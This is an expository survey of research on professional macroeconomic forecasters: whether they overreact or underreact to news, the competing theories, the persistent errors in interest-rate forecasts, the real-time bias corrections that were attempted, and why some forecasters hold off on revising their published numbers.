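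Careless reporting could also produce a negative coefficient. If a forecaster accidentally types a number 0.3 too high, the revision rises by 0.3 and the error falls by 0.3. To check for this, Bordalo and colleagues compared the error at one horizon with the revision at another, and still found overreaction. This addresses slips in single numbers, but it would not catch a passing mood that raised all of a forecaster's numbers at once.

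### How both results can hold

Suppose two forecasters both expect inflation of 2.0%. Actual inflation will be 2.0% plus the effects of energy prices and rents, each of which is equally likely to add or subtract 0.4 points. The first forecaster learns only the effect of energy prices, and the second only the effect of rents. Each should revise by 0.4 points, because the effect they don't know is zero on average. Instead, each revises by 0.6 points.

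| Energy | Rents | Inflation | First forecast | Second forecast | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

When the first forecaster raises the forecast by 0.6, the error is either +0.2 or −0.6, which averages −0.2. The individual coefficient is −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33. When the consensus rises by 0.6, the error is always +0.2, so the consensus coefficient is about +0.33. Each forecaster overreacts to one piece of news and doesn't react to the other.

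In this example, the overreaction improves the consensus. If both forecasters revised correctly, each one's average squared error would fall from 0.20 to 0.16, but the consensus error would rise from 0.02 to 0.08. A client who buys one forecast would want its author to revise less, but someone who reads only the survey average would be worse off if every forecaster did so.

### Diagnostic expectations

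Bordalo and colleagues explain individual overreaction with a theory they call diagnostic expectations. It builds on a 1972 finding by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky that people overestimate the likelihood of outcomes that seem representative of the evidence. In a 2017 draft of the same paper, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues give the example of a firm with exceptional results. Investors exaggerate the chance that it is the next Google because firms like Google are typical of those that do very well, even though they are rare.

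In the formal version, people start from the correct probability of each outcome and inflate it if the news has made that outcome more likely:

distorted probability ∝ p(after news) × [p(after news)/p(without news)]^θ.

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. The parameter θ measures the strength of the distortion, and θ = 0 is the rational case. Suppose bad news should raise the probability of a recession from 5% to 15%. With θ = 0.5, the forecaster multiplies 15% by the square root of 0.15/0.05, and the 85% chance of no recession by the square root of 0.85/0.95. After rescaling, the forecaster's probability of a recession is about 24%.

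For an outcome that follows a bell curve, the distortion enlarges the response to news. In the noisy-information model, a rational forecaster closes a share G of the gap between the old forecast and the new signal, while a diagnostic forecaster closes (1 + θ)G. If G = 0.45 and θ = 0.5, each diagnostic forecaster closes 67.5% of that gap instead of 45%, and so overreacts. The consensus still underreacts, because it closes only 67.5% of the gap to the truth. It would overreact if (1 + θ)G were above 1.

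Bordalo and colleagues estimated θ, the degree of overreaction to news, in three ways and got averages of 0.59, 0.42 and 0.5. At those values, forecasters would respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should.

Two further results support the theory. First, everyone can see long-term bond yields and prices, so forecasters should overreact to them in the same direction, making the consensus less sluggish. The consensus coefficients for long-term interest rates are indeed close to zero. Second, when a series keeps moving the same way for a while after a shock and then partly reverses, forecasters exaggerate both the initial movement and the reversal. They would not do this if they were mechanically projecting recent changes. When Bordalo and colleagues allow for such reversals, they find overreaction even for unemployment and short-term interest rates, the main exceptions in their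 first results.

The theory does less well in explaining why overreaction differs between series. It implies an individual coefficient of

−θ(1 + θ)/[(1 + θ)² + θ²ρ²],

where ρ is the persistence of the series. Overreaction should be weaker for more persistent series, and in the data it is (the correlation is 0.49). But with θ = 0.5 the formula gives −0.31 when ρ is 0.8 and −0.30 when ρ is 1, while the actual coefficients range from −0.59 to +0.34. Bordalo and colleagues get a much better fit by letting θ differ between series. By one of their methods it then ranges from −0.28 for unemployment to 5.46 for federal government consumption, and the theory does not explain why the same people should be so much more excitable about one variable than another. They suggest that forecasters may put more effort into the headline indicators, but they have not tested this.

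### Overconfidence

Forecasters may instead overestimate how precise their own information is. In the noisy-information model, if the forecaster's prior uncertainty and the noise in the signal both have a variance of 1, the right weight on the signal is 0.5. A forecaster who believes that the standard deviation of the noise is half its true size puts the variance at 0.25 and gives the signal a weight of 0.8.

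Overconfidence alone cannot push this weight above 1, because a forecaster who believes a signal is perfect would still give it a weight of only 1. Bordalo and colleagues argue that this favors their own theory, because overconfidence cannot explain a consensus that overreacts. In their data, however, the consensus clearly overreacts only for federal government consumption, and that result is significant only at the 10% level.

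Broer and Kohlhas regressed individual forecasters' inflation errors on information that all of them could see, and found a pattern that neither theory predicts. Forecasters overreacted to the previous survey's consensus and to past inflation, but underreacted to the unemployment rate and to changes in the exchange rate. Diagnostic forecasters would overreact to all of this information. Forecasters who were only overconfident in their private information would make errors unrelated to any public figure, because they would still use public information sensibly given their excessive trust in their own.

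To explain the mixture, Broer and Kohlhas add a second kind of overconfidence, forecasters' belief that they are better informed than others. Most public figures partly reflect what others know, so this belief affects how forecasters read them. Suppose last quarter's consensus rose by 0.5 points. Forecasters who think their colleagues are poorly informed may underreact because they dismiss the rise as unreliable. But they may also overreact, because they think poorly informed people respond only weakly to news, so a rise of 0.5 must mean the news was big. Either effect can dominate.

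Surveys provide direct evidence of both kinds of overconfidence. Forecasters in the US survey also report probabilities for different ranges of inflation, from which one can calculate the interval they think has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. Actual inflation fell inside it only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method. In a New Zealand survey, firm managers' answers implied that they thought their own inflation expectations were 45% more accurate than other people's. Even so, a theory that allows forecasters to overreact or underreact to each public figure is difficult to refute. The best test Broer and Kohlhas offer is the theory's prediction that forecasters underreact more to less precise public figures, and they find this pattern in the data.

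### Selective attention and costly memory

Broer and Kohlhas also discuss a 2021 paper by Kohlhas and Walther, which showed that forecasters who are slow to respond to news also extrapolate from recent outcomes. Kohlhas and Walther explain this by rational but selective attention. Suppose growth depends on demand and costs, and that strong demand tends to come with higher costs, which reduce growth. Forecasters who follow demand closely and costs only loosely will notice most of the rise in demand but little of the rise in costs, so their forecasts will be too high after strong growth. They can still be slow to respond to news on average, because they miss much of the other news.

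This explanation assumes forecasters are rational, so it cannot account for individuals whose own revisions predict their errors. It also assumes they don't fully use the latest growth figure. But Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, found that the US survey's questionnaire prints the latest official figures right next to the boxes where panelists write their forecasts.

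Forecasters may also use the past poorly even when they see the present clearly. Sims assumed that people have limited attention to the world but remember their earlier thoughts perfectly. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2020) instead assumes that people see the latest value perfectly, but that remembering more precisely takes more effort. It measures the precision of memory in bits, as Sims did for attention, and assumes that people choose what to remember as well as they can, given the effort required.

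Let y be the latest value of a series, ρ its persistence and m the forecaster's estimate of its long-run average. The best forecast h periods ahead is

m + ρʰ(y − m).

With perfect memory, the forecaster would eventually learn the true average, and m would stop moving. When recalling past data takes effort, m remains uncertain, so a high value of y also raises m. Suppose m rises by 0.3 for every one-point rise in y. If ρ is 0.9, the forecast for the next period rises by 0.93 when it should rise by 0.90. If ρ is 0, it rises by 0.30 when it should not move at all. Overreaction should therefore be greatest when persistence is low, and it should grow with the horizon, because the long-run average matters more in longer-range forecasts.

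Professional forecasters have databases, and the US survey sends them the figures for recent quarters. If memory is the cause, the limit must be on how much of the past they recall when making a judgement. Limited memory alone also cannot explain why the consensus forecast adjusts slowly, since everyone in the model sees the latest value perfectly. Sung (2021) argues that explaining the survey results requires noise both in processing new information and in remembering old information.

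The four explanations have different implications that researchers can test:

| Explanation | Do own revisions predict own errors? | Weight on public news | If everyone has the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic expectations | Yes | Too high | Overreaction remains, but not for series with no persistence |
| Overconfidence in private information | Yes | Too low | Overreaction disappears |
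| Selective attention | No | Differs between components | Errors depend on which components people follow |
| Costly memory | Yes | Too high | Overreaction remains and is worst at low persistence |

### An experiment without private information

*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment relevant to the last column. Participants saw 40 past values of an artificial series and then forecast it for 40 rounds. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise, so the researchers knew the best possible forecast. They randomly assigned participants to series with different persistence (the size of that fraction).

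Participants overreacted to the most recent value, more so when persistence was low and at longer horizons. Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues note that the overreaction was worst for pure noise, where the latest value doesn't help predict the next.

Overconfidence in private information cannot explain the results, because nobody in the experiment had any. Diagnostic expectations, at least in their basic form, do not fit either. They exaggerate the correct response to news, and the correct response to pure noise is zero, so they predict no response to it. Costly memory fits all three findings, but the fit counts for less because Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues developed the model with the experiment in mind. Afrouzi and colleagues propose a related theory, in which people make imperfect use of past information.

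The experiment shows that people can overreact without private information or a reputation to protect. It is weaker evidence about professionals, who have often followed the same few series for years and should have a good idea of those series' long-run averages. But professionals seem to overreact at long horizons too. Fisher, Melosi and Rast of the Chicago Fed found that professionals' long-run inflation expectations overreact to news, according to Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed*.

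### Fuhrer's dissent

In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer examined individual forecasts from the US and euro-area professional surveys and the Michigan survey of households, and concluded that people underreact. An efficient revision should not depend on the forecaster's own previous forecast, but in all three surveys it does. Fuhrer interprets this as a sign that people smooth out new information instead of taking it in fully. Revisions also respond to the previous median forecast, which Fuhrer considers reasonable because forecasters could not have known it earlier. Fuhrer considers the error-on-revision test able to show that individual errors are predictable, but weak as a test of whether people overreact or underreact.

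But Fuhrer's pattern has other possible explanations. A forecaster who was above last quarter's median and now moves down toward it may be learning from the others or reversing an earlier overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues repeated their test while controlling for each forecaster's distance from the previous consensus. Forecasters still revised too much, often by more than in the original test.

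### Slow at first, too far later

*Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) traces the disagreement partly to timing. It tracks average forecasts of unemployment and inflation after the shocks that account for most of the fluctuations in each. The forecasts moved too little at first but later overshot, as forecasters expected larger and longer-lasting effects than occurred.

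Angeletos and colleagues explain this by combining noisy private information with forecasters' belief that changes last longer than they do. Suppose 80% of a rise in inflation carries over from each quarter to the next, but forecasters believe 90% does. After four quarters, 41% of the rise will remain, but they expect 66%. If they have so far recognized only 45% of the rise, their average forecast includes 0.45 × 66%, or 30%, of it, which is too little. Once they have recognized 70%, their average forecast includes 46%, which is too much.

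A single regression coefficient mixes the two phases. The usual consensus test gives more weight to the early phase, so it indicates underreaction, while Kohlhas and Walther's test gives more weight to the later phase. Angeletos and colleagues find support for both parts of their explanation. Forecasters' predictions at different horizons imply more persistence than the series have, and one forecaster's revisions help predict the errors of others, as expected if each knew something the others did not. Angeletos and colleagues also find that overconfidence adds little to their account.

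### Separating public news from private information

An overall revision can hide opposite mistakes about different kinds of news. Adam and colleagues used the figures on the US survey's questionnaire to separate these mistakes. Panelists had forecast most of these figures a quarter earlier, so the gap between the published figure and a panelist's forecast measures how much public news that panelist received. Adam and colleagues then split each revision into a part due to public news, a part due to the panelist's earlier beliefs and a remainder, and tested which parts predicted the forecast error.

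For all 14 variables, panelists stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs. They usually underreacted to public news, but in most cases they overreacted to the remaining news. Fuhrer and Bordalo et al. may therefore both be partly right, because the same people stick to old forecasts and overreact to some new information.

Adam and colleagues interpret the remainder as private information. Overconfidence in it would explain all three results, since people who put too much trust in past private signals will also put too much trust in the beliefs they formed from them. By their estimates, forecasters underestimate the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five. The forecaster who moved 80% of the way to the signal was at the low end of this range. As a further check, Adam and colleagues replaced each panelist's remainder with the panel average, and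 the errors fell.

That check is not conclusive, because the remainder contains everything that public data and earlier beliefs cannot explain, including arbitrary swings in judgement. Averaging would also remove these swings, and they would look like overreaction even if the forecaster had no private information and was not overconfident.

Taipliadis (2024), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, similarly separates private from public signals in equity analysts' forecasts of company revenues. When a private signal justifies a 1% revision, the average analyst revises by about 0.08 points too much. For public signals, the analyst revises by about 0.03 points too little. These small biases predict errors out of sample, whereas Eva and Winkler had found that whole revisions are poor out-of-sample predictors of individual errors. Taipliadis argues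 that the opposite responses to private and public news partly cancel out when combined.

Forecasters on the US survey would find it harder to exploit such a pattern. They could in principle correct this error themselves, unlike the consensus error, but the median panelist takes part in only about 16 quarterly surveys, too few to estimate a personal bias precisely. They could use an estimate from the whole panel, but the benefit would be small. In Broer and Kohlhas's inflation data, revisions account for only about 2% of the variation in individual errors.

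## Interest-rate forecasts: decades of errors in one direction

Forecasters' errors about growth and inflation are mostly unpredictable. Their errors about US interest rates are the main exception. The three-month Treasury bill rate, which the government pays to borrow for three months, fell from about 15% in 1981 to almost zero after the 2008 financial crisis. Professional forecasters repeatedly lowered their forecasts as the rate fell, but the new forecasts were usually still too high.

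Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, measured the average error in the consensus interest-rate forecasts of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1981 to 2019. It was −0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead, −0.34 at two quarters, −0.52 at three and −0.70 at a year. The year-ahead figure has a standard error of 0.19, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The median panelist's average error a year ahead was −0.62, so the bias was widespread.

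Forecasters expected the rate to return gradually to a normal level, roughly its average over the previous business cycle. While rates were falling in 1985–87, 1991–93 and 2001–03, they kept predicting a rise. When rates did rise, as in 1988–89, 1994 and 1999–2000, they predicted a slower rise than occurred. The OBR's productivity forecasts followed the same pattern.

### Correcting the forecasts in real time

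Eva and Winkler, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether anyone could have corrected such errors at the time. They used consensus forecasts of 23 series three quarters ahead. Twelve series, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, covered the wider economy, and 11, from Blue Chip, covered interest rates and the gaps between them. They used the first 40 quarters of each series only as training data, then corrected each later forecast using only the outcomes known by that date. They also ran the procedure on 10,000 simulated histories with unpredictable errors to see what results chance alone could produce.

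Two of their corrections matter most here. One adds a multiple of the latest revision to the forecast, using the coefficient from the error-on-revision test. The other adds the average past error. The table shows the percentage by which each would have reduced the total squared error after the training period, so a negative number means the correction increased the error. The "hindsight" column uses a coefficient estimated from the whole record.

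| Series | Revisions, hindsight | Revisions, real time | Average error, real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | 21.9 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 19.0 | 18.1 | 12.9 |
| Two-year Treasury yield | 14.3 | 11.2 | 15.4 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 2.5 | −0.1 | 29.5 |
| Baa corporate bond yield | 6.1 | 5.2 | 40.2 |
| Inflation, consumer prices | 2.7 | 1.5 | −7.3 |
| Inflation, GDP price index | 3.4 | −2.3 | −41.6 |
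| Housing starts | 13.2 | 4.7 | −4.3 |
| Real GDP growth | −0.5 | −11.9 | −4.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.3 | −25.1 | −2.9 |

Using past revisions to correct forecasts would have cut the squared error for the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, by about 20%, making the typical miss about 11% smaller. The same method would have raised squared errors by 12% for GDP growth and 25% for unemployment. For the ten-year yield, adding the average past error to each forecast would have cut the squared error by almost 30%.

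Eva and Winkler suspect that one constant bias explains all the interest-rate results. They left the constant term out of the regression of errors on revisions because estimating a second number from little data adds noise. As rates fell, revisions and errors were both negative on average, so a line forced through the origin slopes upward. If revisions averaged −0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, errors averaged −0.5 points, and the two were otherwise unrelated, the slope would still be about 0.44.

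This cannot be the whole explanation for short-term rates. Adjusting federal funds rate forecasts based on their revisions improved them three times as much as adjusting for the average error. Farmer and colleagues also kept the constant in their regression and still found a coefficient of 0.62 for the three-month rate three quarters ahead. Forecasters therefore seem to have made two mistakes. They were slow to recognize each series of rate cuts or rises, which shows up mainly in short-term rates, and they generally expected rates to be too high, which is the main source of error in forecasts of long-term yields.

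Correcting forecasts by the average error improved them for all eight interest rates but for none of the three gaps between rates, such as the difference between ten-year and two-year yields. So forecasters misjudged the general level of rates more than the gaps between them. The eight successes are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the rates mostly fell together.

### The GDP correction in 2020

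Correcting GDP forecasts based on past revisions would have improved them after the 2008 financial crisis, when forecasters cut their growth forecasts too little. In the following decade, the correction made little difference. When the pandemic struck, forecasters cut their forecasts sharply, and the correction cut them further because forecasters had underreacted in the past. But output recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

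Suppose forecasters lower their growth forecast from 2% to −4%, and the past coefficient is 0.5. The correction subtracts another 3 points, giving −7%. If growth turns out to be −1%, the miss doubles from 3 points to 6, and the squared error rises from 9 to 36. The correction failed so badly because it was unusually large and in the wrong direction. Eva and Winkler stress that the size of the shock was not enough to cause the failure, since a shock that the original and corrected forecasts missed equally would have left their relative accuracy unchanged.

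The small gain for consumer price inflation is also fragile. It came largely from 2021 and 2022, when forecasters were slow to recognize the rise in inflation. Between 2007 and 2020, the correction would have made forecasts worse. Eva and Winkler (2023) presented earlier estimates in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Forecast Error Prediction*, which included a constant term and used only the Survey of Professional Forecasters, up to the end of 2021. In those estimates, the correction raised squared errors by 8% for consumer prices, 15% for GDP growth and 27% for unemployment, but still cut them by 19% for the three-month Treasury rate.

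### Whether the test is too weak

Out-of-sample tests have low power when there is little early data, so they can miss a real bias, and the original regressions could still be right. The hindsight column helps to test this possibility because it removes the problem of estimation. For GDP growth and unemployment, even someone who knew the whole-record coefficient in advance would have gained practically nothing after the training period, so low power cannot explain why the correction failed. Low power is a more plausible explanation for inflation measured by the GDP price index, the series behind the 1.23 coefficient, where the whole-record coefficient gains 3.4% and the real-time one loses 2.3%. For housing starts the correction works in real time, but poor early estimates may well account for much of the difference between 13% and 5%.

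The test also has enough power to detect the interest-rate bias, although the Blue Chip series are shorter than most of the others. It would probably have detected an equally large and stable bias in inflation or growth forecasts, but it could have missed a small one. Because a single episode caused so much of the GDP correction's poor performance, the result is better evidence of how risky such a correction is than of how forecasters behave in ordinary times.

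Eva and Winkler tried estimating biases from only the latest 40 quarters at each date, in case the biases changed over time. This generally did not improve the corrections, because using less data made the estimates less precise, which offset the benefit of discarding outdated data.

Leland Farmer, one of the three economists behind the study of Treasury bill forecasts, supports testing out of sample but worries that, with so many series and corrections, some corrections will appear to work by chance. In *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"* (2023), he asks for statistical tests that allow for the number of attempts. This matters most for isolated successes such as housing starts. The interest-rate results are harder to dismiss because several corrections work and the gains for the federal funds rate built up over almost the whole period.

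### Learning about the long run

Farmer and colleagues argue that decades of errors may reflect sensible learning from evidence that arrives very slowly, rather than stubbornness. They doubt that sticky or noisy information explains this case, because professionals follow the news every day and can see exactly what the interest rate is. Forecasters cannot, however, look up how the rate behaves in the long run.

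As an illustration, suppose a forecaster believes that the interest rate averages 5% in the long run, as firmly as if this belief rested on 100 quarters of data. The true average is now 3%. After n quarters in which the rate averages 3%, the best estimate that combines the old belief with the new data is

(100 × 5 + n × 3)/(100 + n).

After 40 quarters the estimate is 4.43%. In ten years the forecaster has closed only 40/140 of the gap, or 29%, and closing half of it takes 25 years. The long-run forecast is too high the whole time, and most revisions are downward. Yet the forecaster never expects the next revision to be downward, because the current estimate is always their best guess of the next figures.

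The model that Farmer and colleagues use is richer, because the long-run level itself can move. The interest rate is the sum of a long-run level, μ, and a temporary deviation from it, x. If ρ is the persistence of x, the forecast h quarters ahead is

μ + ρʰx.

Suppose the rate has just fallen from 6% to 4%. A forecaster who considers the whole fall temporary predicts a rate of 5.3% a year ahead if ρ = 0.76, and 4.7% if ρ = 0.9. One who considers the fall permanent predicts 4%. Forecasters have to learn both how long temporary movements last and how much of each movement is permanent. Different combinations of the two fit the quarter-to-quarter data about equally well, so each new figure helps only a little.

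Farmer and colleagues simulate forecasters who start learning in 1951, when the Federal Reserve regained its independence from the Treasury. These forecasters initially estimate that ρ is about 0.76 and that permanent shocks account for only about 9% of the variance of new shocks to the rate. Those estimates would have been reasonable at the time, because the United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard, and the yield on consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, had stayed below about 6% since 1727. The long rise in rates to the early 1980s and the long fall afterwards had no precedent.

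The simulated forecasters correctly update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. By 2019 their estimate of ρ has risen to about 0.9. Their year-ahead forecasts are too high by 0.51 points on average, compared with 0.70 for the real panel, and they also underreact to news.

Farmer and colleagues tested whether slow learning could produce predictable errors even in forecasters with the right kind of model. They simulated 500 histories, each 275 quarters long. Forecasters who began by underestimating how long interest-rate movements last underreacted, with an average coefficient of 0.41 three quarters ahead, and were still far from the truth after almost 70 years. In a second set of histories, forecasters who began by overestimating how long the movements last overreacted, with a coefficient of about −0.5. When the starting beliefs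 were centred on the truth, the average coefficient was close to zero. The same rational procedure can therefore produce underreaction or overreaction, depending on forecasters' starting beliefs.

This shows that rational learning could have produced the errors, but it is weaker evidence that it did, because Farmer and colleagues chose the 1951 beliefs that best reproduced the forecast errors and some well-known puzzles in bond yields. The close fit is still impressive, since they adjusted only four numbers to match 29 regression coefficients. A similar model fits the Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts less closely. Two years ahead, the simulated forecasts are too high by 1.65 points on average, while the real ones were too high by only 0.27.

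The bond-yield puzzles offer evidence on whether forecasters with money at stake would have avoided the error. If long-term yields reflect traders' forecasts of short-term rates plus a constant premium, long yields should rise after an unusually large gap between long and short yields. In practice they have tended to fall. Bonds priced using the simulated forecasters' predictions would show the same pattern, which suggests that traders were also learning slowly. But many economists attribute the pattern to changes in the premium that investors demand for holding long-term bonds, which need not involve any forecasting error.

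In Farmer and colleagues' model, forecasters cannot use past errors to improve, because they already make the best use of the data given their starting beliefs. The success of the simple corrections is consistent with this. Subtracting the average past error amounts to trusting the last ten or twenty years over the longer history, which worked because rates kept falling. If rates had returned to their old level around 2000, the same rule would have made forecasts worse, and a cautious learner would have done better. Anyone could have corrected the forecasts in real time from the 1990s on, but the evidence comes from a single long decline, so it doesn't prove that it was irrational not to.

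The professionals did almost as well as the simulated learners, whose typical error was only about 3% smaller. Part of this advantage may be because the simulated forecasters know the average interest rate for the whole current quarter, while the real panel has to answer around the middle of it.

### When the bias itself changes

If the economy keeps changing, forecasters may never finish learning. Farmer and colleagues think it plausible that the behaviour of interest rates has changed several times since 1951, and note that occasional changes of this kind could prolong learning for centuries. Frydman and Tabor (2025) argue that some changes are unforeseeable, meaning that nobody could have assigned them a probability beforehand. If so, rational forecasters will make systematic errors whose form changes from one period to the next.

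Tabor's *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* uses the same inflation forecasts that Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied. It reports an error-on-revision coefficient of 1.12 for the 1970s but 0.07 (standard error 0.14) for 1980 to 2019. With break dates chosen by a statistical procedure, the coefficient was significantly positive only from 1972 to early 1974. On this evidence, the famous result for the whole record comes mostly from a few quarters of rapidly rising inflation.

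Stillwagon (2026), which Tabor summarizes in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), also looked for breaks in the inflation regression, using data from 1969 to 2016, but found different dates. The consensus underreacted only after 1999. In earlier periods the coefficient was insignificant, but the average error kept shifting. Individual forecasters overreacted in every period. Both studies found that the consensus coefficient is unstable, but their conflicting results on when it was positive suggest that researchers cannot reliably date the changes from the data even with hindsight, and a forecaster would have had to do so in real time.

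A constant bias can change just as abruptly. For two decades from about 1990, the average inflation forecast of US households in the Michigan survey was too high, and subtracting the average past error would have steadily improved it. After 2020, inflation rose faster than households expected, and the same correction would have made the forecast worse. Eva and Winkler calculate that over the whole period the correction would have reduced squared errors by 3% in real time, compared with 24% with hindsight. In the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which began only in 2013, it would have increased squared errors by 10%.

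Lowering every interest-rate forecast by the old average error has the same weakness. The Federal Reserve raised the federal funds rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, and during that climb the correction made forecasts worse unless they were already too high. Correcting forecasts based on their revisions would probably have worked better, because forecasters had raised their forecasts too slowly in earlier climbs.

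### A benchmark with hundreds of data series

Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, looked for avoidable mistakes using much more information than past errors and revisions. They applied machine learning to year-ahead forecasts of inflation and GDP growth, but not of interest rates. They drew on 92 economic series as they stood at the time, 147 monthly financial series and 87 daily ones. After condensing these and adding other information, such as earlier survey results, they had about 70 possible predictors for each forecast.

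With so many predictors and so few past quarters, an ordinary regression would fit mostly noise. The program therefore relied on **regularization**, which deliberately shrinks a statistical model's estimates so that it fits less noise, at the price of some bias. Each quarter it worked in four steps:

1. It estimated many versions of the model, with different amounts of shrinkage and different lengths of past data.
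2. It checked which version would have forecast best in the most recent years.
3. It used that version to make one forecast, from information that was public before the survey's deadline and the human forecast itself.
4. It moved forward a quarter and started again.

From 1995 to 2018, the program's squared error was lower than the median professional forecast's by 15% for inflation and 12% for GDP growth. In the last five years of that period, it was 37% and 18% lower, because the professionals repeatedly overpredicted both. But the program missed the 2007–09 recession as badly as they did. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that such a miss should not count as bias, since hundreds of data series available at the time did not help predict the recession.

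The program made almost no use of past revisions, giving the latest revision of the inflation forecast no weight in 88 of 94 quarters. Bianchi and colleagues also tried the simple revision correction on its own, and it raised squared errors for inflation by 29% to 69%, depending on how much past data they used. This is far worse than the 2.3% loss in Eva and Winkler's table, partly because the regression included a constant.

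Avoiding hindsight completely is difficult. Bianchi and colleagues gave the program the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as a recession signal, because economists knew by the mid-1990s that it was useful. They excluded measures of credit risk, whose importance became clear only after 2008. But they chose their statistical method, the elastic net, after comparing it with several others, and statisticians introduced it only in 2005. A forecaster in 1995 had the data but could not have run this program. Forecasters could have run it by 2013, when the gains were largest.

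If the errors arose mainly because panelists had different, noisy information, a program given everyone's current forecasts should do much better than one given only the median panelist's. Bianchi and colleagues found little improvement and consider this explanation unlikely. Their conclusion fits the Survey of Professional Forecasters, where using every forecast raised the reduction in squared error only from 15% to 18% for inflation and from 12% to 13% for growth. It fits the Blue Chip panel less well, because the reduction there rose from 16% to 24% for inflation and from about 12% to 25% for growth.

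Bianchi and colleagues instead blame excessive reliance on judgement. On average, the program gave the median professional's forecast a weight of only 0.40 for inflation and 0.45 for growth, and relied on public data for the rest. Some of this may be a side effect of regularization, which tends to pull weights towards zero. But Eva and Winkler found similar evidence with a much simpler method. Panelists whose forecasts were above the consensus in one survey tended to be too high in the next, and those below it too low. Correcting for this in real time reduced squared errors for all 23 series, by 1% to 21%, and the gains accumulated steadily. Any panelist could have made this correction, because last quarter's consensus is public.

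## Private forecasters' published numbers: reasons not to revise and reasons to stand apart

A forecaster at a bank or consulting firm has clients, employers and competitors, and may benefit from publishing a number that differs from what they believe. Researchers who test forecasts for predictable errors usually assume that this doesn't happen. If it does, a predictable error in the published number would be weak evidence about the forecaster's judgement, and better data or training would not remove it.

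### Forecasts that stay put and then jump

The financial data company Bloomberg runs a survey of economic forecasts with no deadlines, so participants can change a forecast whenever they like. Anyone with a Bloomberg terminal can see each institution's current forecast, the date it last changed and the average forecast. Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, used this survey to follow about 100 forecasters a year from 2010 to 2019 as they predicted US consumer price inflation for the current calendar year.

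In an average month, 43% of the forecasters changed their forecast. A typical forecaster made about five changes a year, averaging 0.25 points each, although a new official inflation figure came out every month. The survey accepts only one decimal place, but rounding explains little of this. Baley and Turen found much the same pattern in a survey that accepts three.

Forecasters revised their numbers less often as the year went on, even though the annual figure was becoming easier to predict. By the last forecast of the year, eleven of the twelve monthly figures that make up the annual one are already public, and a forecast that assumes the twelfth will resemble the eleventh will almost certainly be close. Yet the panel's errors were still well above zero then, and they had shrunk more slowly over the year than the errors of this simple rule.

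Readers could have reduced this error at the time, because the screen shows how old each forecast is. Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2018), in *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates*, studied the same survey from 2007 to 2014. For each month, they averaged the newly changed forecasts and the unchanged ones separately, and the newly changed forecasts were consistently more accurate.

An unchanged forecast may only mean that the forecaster wasn't paying attention, as in sticky-information models. Baley and Turen offer two reasons to doubt this. First, the simplest sticky-information model assumes that the chance of an update doesn't depend on the forecast's age, but in the survey it fell from about 50% for a forecast that had just changed to below 30% after six months and about 10% after eleven, even allowing for lasting differences between forecasters. Second, many participants forecast this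 year's and next year's inflation at the same time. Six months before the end of the year, those who changed next year's number left this year's alone about 20% of the time, so they had evidently logged in and decided not to change it. The share rose later in the year, but that is weaker evidence, since news in November can matter for next year and barely affect this year's average.

### A fixed cost of changing the number

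In Baley and Turen's model, forecasters learn every month and update their beliefs correctly, but don't always publish the result. If f is the published forecast, x the outcome and F the consensus, a forecaster's loss each month is

(f − x)² + w(f − F)² + k if f has changed.

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes distance from the consensus. Each revision also adds a fixed penalty k, whatever its size. This penalty could represent the effort of preparing a new forecast, but Baley and Turen think it more likely represents the risk of looking erratic. They chose w = 0.73 and k = 0.06 to make simulated forecasters behave like the real ones.

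Suppose a forecaster believes inflation will be B. Looking only at the current month, the best number to publish is

(B + wF)/(1 + w),

and changing the forecast is worthwhile only if the old one is more than √(k/(1 + w)), or about 0.19 points, away from it. Take a forecaster whose published number is 2.0%. If they now believe inflation will be 1.5% and expect a consensus of 2.0%, the best number is 1.7%, so they publish that. If they believe inflation will be 2.5% and expect a consensus of 1.5%, the best number is about 2.1%, so they leave the forecast at 2.0%, half a point below what they believe.

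Baley and Turen argue that this behaviour also makes forecasters appear to overreact. They regress each forecaster's errors on their revisions, adding a term for the gap between the consensus and the forecaster's previous forecast. In the Bloomberg data, the coefficient on the revision averages −0.76.

Waiting can produce such a result. In a simple case, everyone starts at 2%, then news arrives that inflation will be 3%. Half the panel moves to 3% and half waits, so the consensus is 2.5%. Those who moved have a revision of 1 point and no error, while those who waited have no revision and an error of 1 point. All of them started equally far from the consensus, so the regression attributes the difference in errors to the revisions and gives a coefficient of −1, although nobody overreacted. Without the extra term, the coefficient would be zero if bad news were as common as good. Waiting therefore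 cannot explain the negative coefficients that Bordalo and colleagues found with the simpler test.

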